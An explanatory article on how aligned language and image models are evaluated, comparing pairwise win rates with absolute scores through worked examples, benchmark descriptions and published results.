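# Win rates and absolute metrics in evaluating aligned generative models

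## How aligned models are compared

A generative model produces new text, images or other content in response to a request, called a prompt. Language models, which write text, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of documents. That training alone does not make them good at following instructions, so developers apply an alignment method, a further procedure that makes a model's outputs fit human preferences or instructions better. Several alignment methods exist, and anyone who proposes a new one has to show that it works better than the old ones.

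Researchers compare aligned models in two main ways. They can measure how often a judge prefers the new model's output to an opponent's, which gives a win rate, or they can score each output by itself, which gives an absolute metric.

### The methods under comparison

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of the common alignment methods. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers continue the model's training on those examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained its InstructGPT models on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting model usually becomes the starting point for whatever method comes next.

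Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two stages. Labellers compare outputs written for the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually one called PPO, then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. Pushed too far, this produces text that scores well and reads badly, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

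maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for output y to prompt x, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the starting model. KL measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can train the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's.

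Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n outputs for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses this method in its experiments because it is simple and compares well with reinforcement learning. Its drawback is that every answer the user receives takes as much computation as generating n answers.

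### Why there is no answer key

Most requests to a language model can't be graded against an answer key the way a multiple-choice test can. Many different stories, for example, could satisfy the same request for a short story. When Ouyang and colleagues' contractors sorted prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers, about 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering.

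Comparing each output with a reference answer is still possible, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is hard to collect enough reference answers to cover the range of valid ones. Summarisation researchers had already run into this problem with ROUGE, a long-established metric that scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked ROUGE against their labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE gave the higher score to the labellers' favourite about 57% of the time when both summaries came from supervised models. When both came from models trained with human feedback, the kind alignment researchers wanted to measure, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

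That leaves judgement. Somebody, or some model, has to read the outputs and say how good they are.

### One prompt, two evaluations

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the answers a judge compares. A user asks what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with no alignment training, replies with three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

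In pairwise evaluation, the judge sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In this example, the judge was GPT-4, and it chose Vicuna's answer as more helpful, relevant and detailed. It also rated the answer accurate, which was too lenient, because Vicuna wrote that bond purchases may raise mortgage rates, while textbook economics holds that they lower them. The choice of Vicuna is still easy to defend, because the other answer was close to useless.

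In pointwise evaluation, the judge sees one answer at a time and grades it on a fixed scale. For example, GPT-4 might give LLaMA's answer 2 out of 10 and Vicuna's 7. Evaluators can then compare the marks, even though the judge never compared the answers directly.

One prompt is weak evidence, so researchers compare models on a whole prompt set and average the results. Suppose that over 100 prompts Vicuna wins 70 comparisons against LLaMA, ties 10 and loses 20. If a tie counts as half a win, Vicuna's win rate is 75%. LLaMA is the baseline, or fixed opponent. Readers need to know the baseline, the judge and how ties were counted to interpret a win rate. A pointwise average needs no opponent. On Zheng and colleagues' own set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4's marks averaged 2.61 for LLaMA-13B and 6.39 for Vicuna-13B, a very large improvement. The improvement was modest on MMLU, a multiple-choice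 test of knowledge scored with an answer key, where the same two models scored 47.0 and 52.1.

The judge may be a person, a general-purpose language model or a reward model. Language models took over much of the judging after 2023 because they are cheap and early checks were encouraging. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, so a good part of the high agreement comes from leaving out the close calls.

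### From percentages to scores

A win rate describes two models. To rank twenty of them, researchers need a way to combine many pairwise results into one score per model, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It assigns each competitor a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

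p(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1, so the corresponding gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Gaps add, so if A leads B by 1.10 and B leads C by 1.10, then A leads C by 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and a win rate of 90%. This 90% is a prediction from the model's assumption and doesn't require comparing A with C directly. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero.

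Elo ratings express win rates as differences in points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. A reader can calculate the expected win rate between any two models from the difference in their ratings.

The formula is also used in training. Developers fit a reward model by choosing scores that make the outputs labellers preferred likely to win. DPO replaces the score with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). A model's full reward contains another term that takes a great deal of computation, but this term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both outputs and cancels in the subtraction. This cancellation makes DPO practical. Many aligned models have therefore been trained on pairwise comparisons well before they are evaluated with them.

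### The main instruments

Four public instruments recur throughout the literature.

AlpacaEval is an automatic pairwise benchmark of 805 instructions. In the version that Dubois and colleagues describe, GPT-4 Turbo supplied the baseline answers, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimated the probability that the evaluated model's answer to each instruction was better than the baseline's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

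Arena-Hard (in full, Arena-Hard-Auto) is also pairwise and automatic, but its prompts are harder. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from real users, used a language model to grade them for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and kept 500. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which gives 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgements into a ranking.

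Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one before learning which models they were. The site has no fixed prompt set or baseline, so it publishes Elo-style ratings instead of a single win rate. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

MT-Bench is the benchmark in this group that relies mainly on pointwise scoring. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both replies out of 10. A model's overall score is the average over all 160 replies. Zheng and colleagues also ran pairwise comparisons on the same questions, but they recommended scoring single answers when comparing many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

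These descriptions date from 2023 and 2024, and the GPT-4 models in them are now several generations old. The benchmarks have remained in use to some degree. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) still counted AlpacaEval and MT-Bench among the most widely used automatic benchmarks for instruction following, and tested Arena-Hard's judging prompt. There is less evidence for 2026. *FairJudge* (2026) cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as established frameworks, so researchers still refer to them, but this gives little indication of how many still run them.

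### How the win rate became the headline

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and reported both win rates and absolute ratings. Their main chart showed how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, reached 61%, while a supervised model ten times its size reached 43%. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, earned a perfect overall mark 45% of the time, against 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the human-written summaries. The 23% figure shows that the human-written summaries left much room for improvement, which the preference figures could not show.

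The InstructGPT paper kept both win rates and absolute metrics but shifted the emphasis to win rates. In the abstract, Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. Their main charts used a 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models compared. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples. Ratings from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no checks appeared later in the paper. On tasks that had to stick to a supplied text, labellers found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. These rates are perhaps the easiest numbers in the paper to interpret without knowing anything about the comparison model.

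Rafailov and colleagues evaluated DPO on one artificial task and on two more realistic ones, summarization and dialogue. In the artificial task, writing positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they plotted that reward against the distance from the starting model. They explained that no true reward was available for summarization and dialogue, so they used win rates, with GPT-4 in place of human judges. Against human-written summaries, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%.

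Rafailov and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. In direct comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when told to pick the better and more concise summary, and 47% when told only to pick the better one. Both GPT-4 figures are close to an even split on a few hundred comparisons, but changing the instruction moved DPO from slightly ahead to slightly behind. The researchers used the concise version for their main results because it tracked human judgements more closely.

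Pairwise benchmarks also spread because they were inexpensive and convenient. Li and colleagues estimated that evaluating one model cost about $10 on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench and $20 on Arena-Hard. They also reported how often each benchmark clearly separated two models, meaning that the confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. Among twenty leading models, this was true for 87% of pairs on Arena-Hard and 83% on AlpacaEval, both pairwise benchmarks, against 23% on MT-Bench, which is pointwise. The gap cannot all be attributed to the pairwise format, since MT-Bench also had far fewer prompts and Li and colleagues were presenting a benchmark of their own. Both they and Dubois and colleagues measured success by agreement with the Chatbot Arena rankings, which are built from pairwise votes, so even pointwise benchmarks were judged against pairwise results.

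## What a win percentage keeps and what it discards

A win rate is an average over comparisons. For model π against baseline b, it is

W(π, b) = E[ P(y beats y′ | x) ]

Here x is a prompt from the prompt set, y is an output from π, and y′ is an output from b. P is the chance that the judge prefers y, with a tie counting as half a win. E is the average over prompts and each model's possible outputs. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the same expectation as a training target, tuning an image generator to win more often against its own previous version. Evaluators estimate the expectation from a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, often with one output per model for each prompt.

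Each comparison enters the average as a number between 0 and 1. The judge only has to decide which output is better, so nobody has to agree on what 7 out of 10 means. One unusual result also can't distort the total much, since with 100 prompts each one moves the win rate by at most one percentage point. Some researchers go further and argue that preference data can support no other kind of measure. But most of the information about how good each output is gets lost before the averaging starts.

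### Level

Suppose a judge would score every answer from a model 2 out of 10 and every answer from the baseline 1 out of 10. The model wins every comparison, so its win rate is 100%, even though both models are poor. A model that scores 10 against a baseline's 9 on every prompt also has a win rate of 100%.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, and the Bradley–Terry model makes it easy to see why. Let r(x, y) be the hidden score of output y for prompt x, and add a constant c(x) to the score of every output for that prompt. The constant can be different for each prompt. The probability that y beats y′ becomes

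σ([r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The constant cancels, so every comparison has the same odds as before. Any set of votes is equally likely whether the answers to a prompt are all excellent or all dreadful, provided the gaps between them are the same. Even a million votes therefore can't help distinguish the two cases. This applies to any number of models, so a leaderboard built from votes has the same limitation as a single win rate.

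Since c(x) can vary between prompts, comparisons can't show which prompts a model handles well. A model that writes good poems but gets most of its sums wrong might win 75% of comparisons on each task if the baseline is somewhat worse at both.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, makes the broader point that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves every verdict about which output is better unchanged. If a judge always picks the higher-scoring output, its verdicts therefore don't show even the size of the gaps between scores. A judge that sometimes picks the weaker output, in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, does reveal the gaps, because close pairs produce more split votes. Neither kind of judge reveals how good the outputs are in absolute terms. Measuring that requires scoring the outputs directly or using a baseline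 whose quality is already known from another source.

### Margin

If a judge scores answers out of 10, a model could beat the baseline by 0.2 points on 90 of 100 prompts and lose by 6 points on the other 10. Its win rate would be 90%, but its mean score would be 0.42 points lower than the baseline's, since (90 × 0.2 − 10 × 6) / 100 = −0.42.

The 90% figure assumes that the judge always picks the output with the higher mark. If the judge instead follows the Bradley–Terry model, with one mark equal to one unit of hidden score, a lead of 0.2 wins only 55% of the time and a deficit of 6 wins about 0.2% of the time. The expected win rate is then 0.9 × 0.550 + 0.1 × 0.002, or about 49.5%. Noise in the judge's choices restores some information about margins, because tiny leads now count for little more than ties. A benchmark that averages a judge's probabilities, as AlpacaEval does, can keep some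 of this information in the same way. But the win rate still barely distinguishes between large margins, because a 6-point deficit is already an almost certain loss and a 9-point deficit can lower the chance of winning only slightly further.

*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compares global scores, which are absolute metrics calculated over a whole test set, with Bradley–Terry rankings of the same models. One of its datasets, Jigsaw, contains 63,812 online comments and the outputs of nine classifiers that detect toxic language. Each classifier rates each comment from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In each pairwise comparison, the classifier whose rating was closer to the correct label won.

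One of the nine classifiers, XGBoost, output only zeros and ones, so when it was right, it beat a rival that had output 0.97. Its wrong outputs were as far off as possible, but each lost it only one comparison per rival. XGBoost had the lowest accuracy of the nine, at 75.4%, yet the Bradley–Terry ranking put it first. The two most accurate classifiers, both at 89.5%, came fifth and sixth. When Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every classifier's output to 0 or 1, XGBoost fell to last place, and the correlation between the Bradley–Terry and accuracy rankings rose from −0.23 to 0.93. The accuracy figures are approximate because the official labels were unavailable and they used the classifiers' majority vote instead, but that doesn't explain a reversal this large.

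The problem was much smaller on SST-5, where eight classifiers sorted 2,210 reviews into five grades of sentiment. The pairwise and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Discarding the margin distorts a ranking most when one competitor's winning margins are systematically smaller than its losing margins.

### Rare failures

Suppose two medical assistants each answer 1,000 questions and beat the same baseline on 700. Assistant A's 300 losses are all answers slightly less clear than the baseline's. Assistant B's losses include 10 answers that recommend a dangerous dose. Both have a win rate of 70%, because a dangerous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly less clear one.

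A mean score would barely separate A and B either. If a dangerous answer scores 1 and a dull one scores 6, the ten dangerous answers lower B's average by 0.05 points. A count of dangerous answers shows the difference, with 0 for A and 10 for B.

In general, ruining 5% of a model's outputs can lower its win rate by at most five percentage points, however bad the damage is. Levtsov and Ustalov tested this kind of damage on CEval, a dataset of 488 texts that six systems had rewritten to reverse their emotional tone. They added long random strings to a random 5% of each system's outputs, then ranked the six damaged copies alongside the six originals.

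One absolute metric in the experiment was edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn an output into the reference text. A system called MICE had the second-best average distance of the six originals, 230, but the damage raised it to 384, worse than all six. Its Bradley–Terry score fell only from 0.093 to 0.077, still about three times the scores of the two weakest undamaged systems. These scores imply that the intact MICE would beat the damaged copy in about 55% of comparisons.

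This insensitivity may come from a metric's bounded scale as well as from the pairwise format. The experiment also included chrF, an absolute metric that measures overlap in short character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, and MICE's chrF score fell only from 73.7 to 72.2. Edit distance has no upper limit, so a few enormous strings can dominate its average, while a bounded metric limits how much each output can affect the average.

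Levtsov and Ustalov also used synthetic data. They simulated three classifiers that answered 1,000 questions at random, so none was better than another. Accuracy and the other global scores were 0.5 for all three, but the Bradley–Terry ranking placed one above the others, which they attribute to its larger number of evaluated pairs. In another simulation, they varied the gap between models and found that pairwise comparison ranked them reliably once the gap was fairly large, for example 10% in the probability given to a class.

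Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that global scores give more reliable rankings overall but can underrate strong models that make rare, significant errors, which pairwise comparison is good at finding. Whether those models are really underrated depends on how they will be used. Random strings at the end of some outputs may come from an easily fixed formatting fault, and someone choosing a model to develop further would want to look past it. Someone about to give a model to patients, or let it delete files, should want the errors to count, because ninety slightly better explanations don't make up for one dangerous dose. Levtsov and Ustalov acknowledge that a 5% error rate can be a substantial difference, and they recommend filtering out extreme cases or using several metrics.

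The study covers three datasets, mostly from before large language models were common, and closeness to a known answer decided every comparison. It is therefore good evidence about what happens when evaluators turn scores into wins, but weaker evidence about human or language-model judges. These judges may react strongly to a page of random characters, but each still has only one vote per comparison.

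### Win rates computed from image scores

People who collect human votes usually don't record how strong each preference is. Evaluators in image generation research often have this information but discard it.

Most of this research concerns diffusion models, which generate an image by removing random noise in small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, extends DPO to these models. Its labelled pairs are pairs of images.

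Researchers commonly evaluate the tuned model with automatic scorers. PickScore and HPSv2, which were trained on people's choices between images, each give an image and its prompt a single number. Other scorers estimate how attractive an image is or how well it matches the prompt. The evaluator generates one image with the tuned model and one with the starting model, scores both, and counts a win if the tuned model's image scores higher. Many papers also report the mean scores. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, lists them with error bars in its appendix.

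*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for its method, DMPO, and for several rivals. The two measures agree in most of its results. The table below shows one case where they agree and three where they don't. The starting model is SDXL, a widely used open image generator, and DSPO is another successor to Diffusion-DPO. HPSv2 refers to both a scorer and a set of test prompts.

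| Tuning method | Scorer | Test prompts | Share of prompts won | Mean before tuning | Mean after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | PickScore | HPSv2 | 70.50% | 0.2271 | 0.2314 |
| SFT | HPSv2 | PartiPrompts | 66.58% | 0.2714 | 0.2701 |
| DSPO | HPSv2 | PartiPrompts | 65.17% | 0.2714 | 0.2714 |
| SFT | Aesthetics | HPSv2 | 61.25% | 6.1125 | 6.0638 |

In the second row, supervised fine-tuning improved the score on 66.58% of the prompts but slightly lowered the average. If both figures come from the same images, the average loss must have been at least about twice as large as the average win. Together, the figures suggest that fine-tuning made most images a little better and some considerably worse, which neither figure shows alone.

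Li, Xu and colleagues' results for DMPO show the opposite pattern on aesthetics. On the HPSv2 prompts, DMPO won only 47.75% of comparisons with SDXL, although the mean aesthetic score rose from 6.1125 to 6.1883. This case is weaker evidence because the same mean appears in their results for a different starting model, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

The choice of measure can also change the order of rival methods. Hu and colleagues compared five tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, and the top three on PickScore ranked differently by win rate than by mean score. SePPO won the largest share of prompts (82.68%), followed by their own Diff.-NPO (81.60%) and SPIN (81.32%). Diff.-NPO had the highest mean PickScore (21.48), followed by SPIN (21.43) and SePPO (21.40). These gaps are small and may be noise. PickScore was also one of the five scorers used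 to select Diff.-NPO's training images, so that method's results may partly reflect training towards the metric.

A model can win a large majority of comparisons even when its average score is only slightly higher. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics in 74.2% of 2,500 comparisons. Its mean score was 5.527, compared with 5.380 for Diffusion-DPO, a difference of about 0.15 on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

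Mean scores also show how high each model scores, not just which one wins. On a standard set of test prompts, Li, Xu and colleagues' tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the original on 82.4% of prompts by PickScore. Yet the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator, had higher means than their tuned model on all five scorers. The 82.4% win rate is correct, but it doesn't show whether someone choosing an image generator today should pick the tuned model.

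Training on pairs has a similar weakness. Diffusion-DPO rewards a model for reducing its error on the preferred image relative to its error on the rejected one, and it measures both errors against the starting model's. If both errors start at 1.0, then rise to 1.2 on the preferred image and 1.5 on the rejected one, the objective counts this as an improvement, although the model has become worse at producing both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that as Diffusion-DPO training continued, the error on preferred images kept rising and the outputs became oversaturated or distorted.

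The way evaluators select images can also hide failures. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) describes generating five images per prompt and comparing only the one with the median PickScore. This makes the win rate steadier, as intended, but a model whose worst image in every five is very bad can have the same win rate as one whose worst image is fine.

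### Automatic wins and human wins

A PickScore win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's image scores higher than another's, even if only in the fourth decimal place. It is not the share of people who prefer that model's images. Suppose a tuned model's image leads by 0.2 units of hidden score on every prompt. An automatic scorer that measures this perfectly gives a win rate of 100%, but people who choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts would prefer the tuned model's image 55% of the time. Automatic and human win rates can therefore differ greatly even when the scorer has learned people's preferences without error.

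Human studies in this field tend to be much smaller. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes one in which 12 people compared images from two versions of a generator called Qwen-Image on 100 prompts. The versions differed only in the reward model used to train them. People preferred the version trained with the newer reward model in 77.5% of comparisons. They voted without giving scores, so nobody can calculate how strong their preferences were.

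Researchers can recover some detail by asking more than one question. In a human study, Li, Xu and colleagues asked people which image they preferred overall, which was more visually appealing regardless of the prompt, and which matched the prompt better. The answers separate visual appeal from how well an image matches the prompt, but they still don't show how strong each preference was.

### A statistic that keeps the margin

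When scores exist, evaluators can average the differences between them instead of counting wins. Li compares the two approaches. For each pair of outputs, d is the score of one output minus the score of the other. The sign statistic is the share of pairs in which d is above zero, and the margin statistic is the mean of d. When each pair compares a model with a baseline, the sign statistic is the model's automatic win rate, and the margin statistic is the difference between the two mean scores. That difference still doesn't show whether the scores are high or low, so the two means are worth reporting separately.

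Li's own experiment tests whether a language model finds good answers more probable than bad ones. It uses 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Each answer's score is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigns to it. Two Qwen2.5 models were almost level on the sign statistic. The instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly, and the untuned model with 7 billion ranked 72.6%. But the smaller model had a larger mean margin between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, 0.267 compared with 0.201, and the 95% intervals (roughly 0.24 to 0.30 and 0.18 to 0.22) don't overlap.

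Larger margins here do not necessarily mean better judgement. Li warns that a likely answer may not be useful or correct, and that length, formatting and rare words affect log-probabilities.

The mean margin is more sensitive to outliers than the win percentage. Among 1,000 pairs, one pair with a difference of 500 moves the mean margin by 0.5 but the win percentage by at most 0.1 percentage points. Log-probabilities produce such extreme values because a model can assign a sequence a probability close to zero.

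It can also require more data. Li uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds whatever the shape of the data. To estimate a mean margin to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have K independent pairs, where

K ≥ (R² / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

R is the width of the range of possible differences. For the sign statistic, each result is 0 or 1, so R is 1, and 738 pairs are enough to estimate the share of wins to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. With marks from 1 to 10, differences run from −9 to 9, so R is 18, and estimating the mean margin to within half a point takes 2,391 pairs. Doubling the range quadruples the number of pairs needed. These figures are cautious. At 5,120 pairs, the bound for the sign statistic is ±1.9 percentage points, while resampling Li's data gives about ±1.2.

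One remedy is clipping, which caps the size of any difference. It controls outliers and reduces R, but discards some of the information the margin statistic was meant to keep. In the example with 90 wins by 0.2 points and 10 losses by 6, clipping every difference at 1 point changes the total from −42 to 90 × 0.2 − 10 × 1 = +8. The model that was behind by 0.42 points per prompt is now ahead by 0.08. Any cap below 1.8 points also reverses the result, so a reader can't interpret a clipped margin without knowing the cap.

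## The argument that preference data support only win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that researchers should understand all learning from preference data through win rate, even though it discards information about how good the outputs are and most information about how far apart they are in quality. Their argument rests on a proof that only a form of win rate meets two conditions that, in their view, a sensible evaluation must meet.

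### The conditions and the theorem

They define an evaluation as a rule that takes a distribution of prompts, the model being evaluated, a baseline, and the judge's preference probability, P(y beats y′ | x), and returns one number. The researcher chooses the prompts and the baseline.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, with one prompt, one fixed output from the model and one from the baseline. The evaluation must then equal h(P) for some strictly increasing function h. Without this condition, a model could score well by writing the output the judge likes less.

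Prevalence-consistency requires an evaluation to weight prompts and outputs by how often they occur. If 30% of the prompts are about coding and 70% about cooking, the overall result must be 0.3 times the coding result plus 0.7 times the cooking result. Likewise, an answer that the model writes 80% of the time must get 80% of the weight, and the same rule applies to the baseline's answers.

Any prompt set is a mixture of single prompts, and any model is a mixture of single outputs for each prompt. An evaluator can therefore break every evaluation down into the simplest case, apply h there, and add up the results by weight. That leaves only

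W_h(π, b) = E[ h( P(y beats y′ | x) ) ]

Zhang and Ranganath call this an h-win rate. If h(P) = P, it is the ordinary win rate. The function h has to apply to each pair of outputs before any averaging. Computing an ordinary win rate for each prompt, transforming it and then averaging breaks prevalence-consistency.

### Ranking accuracy and average reward

Zhang and Ranganath use the theorem to criticise two common alternatives. One is ranking accuracy on stored pairs, the share of pairs in which the model assigns the preferred output a higher probability. Li measured this on RewardBench.

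Ranking accuracy can be misleading because the stored outputs may be ones the model would almost never write. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three possible answers, a, b and c. The judge slightly prefers a to b and greatly prefers both to c, but the stored pairs contain only a and b. Suppose the trained model gives answer a 6% of the time, b 4% and c 90%. It ranks every stored pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, even though it usually gives the worst answer. Ranking accuracy is still a reasonable measure of whether a model can tell good answers from bad, which is what Li wanted to know.

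The other alternative, average reward, meets both conditions under the Bradley–Terry model, where the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two rewards. In that model, average reward is an h-win rate with h(P) = ln(P / (1 − P)), plus a constant that depends only on the baseline.

Zhang and Ranganath object that preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. If they actually do so 65% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results. How much this objection matters depends on the dataset. In their experiments, a reward model that assumed Bradley–Terry predicted the judge's labels better than an unrestricted comparison model on OpenAssistant data (82.8% against 80.5%), but worse on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (81.4% against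 85.2%).

### Evidence from outside the comparisons

The theorem's inputs do not include whether an answer is correct. If a judge prefers a confident wrong proof to a hesitant right one 60% of the time, the wrong proof scores higher on every h-win rate. An answer key would reveal the error, and the theorem does not rule out using one. Zhang and Ranganath limit their conclusion to evaluation "based on preference data alone", but their subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate", omits that restriction.

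Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, treat the limits of comparison data as a reason to collect a different kind of data. They prove that no training procedure that uses only which output won each comparison can always find the model a developer would most prefer, however many comparisons there are. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B makes an improvement worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. B wins on two of the three prompts, although A is far more valuable. This result is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's theorem about what comparisons can support, and shows that this may not be what the developer needs.

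How often people choose one output over another doesn't show how much better it is. Nearly everyone would pick a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assigns both improvements about the same size.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, across more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than voting alone. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on votes. This suggests that the amounts contain information that votes lack, although a model trained on amounts has an advantage at predicting them. Some large payments may also reflect corrupted text, since the rejected answer in Whitfill and Slocum's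 example of a high payment reads "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message.

### Averages and worst cases

Prevalence-consistency also excludes some measures that use only preference data. Suppose model A beats the baseline 90% of the time on English prompts and 30% of the time on Swahili prompts. If half the prompts are in each language, its win rate is 60%. A public service that has to work in both languages might judge A by its worse result, 30%. This rule is coherent, but it violates prevalence-consistency because the result for the mixture is not the weighted average of the results for its parts. Requiring a win rate above 50% in every language also violates it.

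Zhang and Ranganath defend the condition by arguing that an evaluation should reflect the prompts the researcher chose and the outputs the model produces. This is a good reason to average when measuring how a model performs in typical use, but a weaker one when failure for one group of users would be enough to rule the model out.

### The choice of h

The theorem does not specify h, and the ranking of two models can depend on the choice of h. Suppose model B beats the same baseline 62% of the time in both languages.

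| h(P) | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (ordinary win rate) | 0.600 | 0.620 | B |
| ln(P / (1 − P)) (log-odds) | 0.675 | 0.490 | A |
| ln P | −0.655 | −0.478 | B |

Log-odds give more weight to wins that are almost certain. Raising P from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40, although both changes add 0.09 to the ordinary win rate. A's strong results in English therefore outweigh its weak ones in Swahili. The logarithm of P instead penalises low values heavily.

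There is a practical argument for the ordinary win rate that doesn't depend on the theorem. Most evaluations collect one vote per pair of outputs. Counted as 1 or 0, those votes average out to the right value of P. Averaging doesn't work for log-odds, because a single vote of 1 or 0 corresponds to infinite log-odds. With one vote per pair and no further assumptions, an evaluator can estimate only linear functions of P without bias. Estimating log-odds requires repeated votes on the same pair or a model such as Bradley–Terry.

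Zhang and Ranganath also prove that under Bradley–Terry every choice of h has the same optimum. If rewards are finite and training can reach any model, the best model writes the highest-reward output for every prompt. That output has the best chance of winning against any baseline output, so it maximises every increasing function of that chance. In the example, a model that won 90% of the time in English and 62% in Swahili would score higher than both A and B under every h. The result doesn't determine the order of models below the optimum, so a choice between only A and B still depends on h, as the table shows.

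Training usually stops short of that optimum deliberately, because RLHF penalises distance from the starting model. With the penalty, the ideal model multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(h̄ / β), where h̄ is the output's average h(P) against the baseline and β is the penalty weight. With β = 0.1 and a baseline that always writes the same output, the multiplier for an output that wins 90% of the time is about 55 times that for one that wins half the time if h is the ordinary win rate, and about 3.5 billion times if h is log-odds, the choice that corresponds to RLHF. Different choices of h therefore lead to very different ideal models.

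In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, training difficulties hid this difference. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model towards several versions of h, under various penalties, and no version was consistently best. On Anthropic's data, the model's ordinary win rate against the starting model ended between 43% and 70% when trained for ordinary win rate, and between 42% and 70% when trained for log-odds.

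### People with unequal stakes

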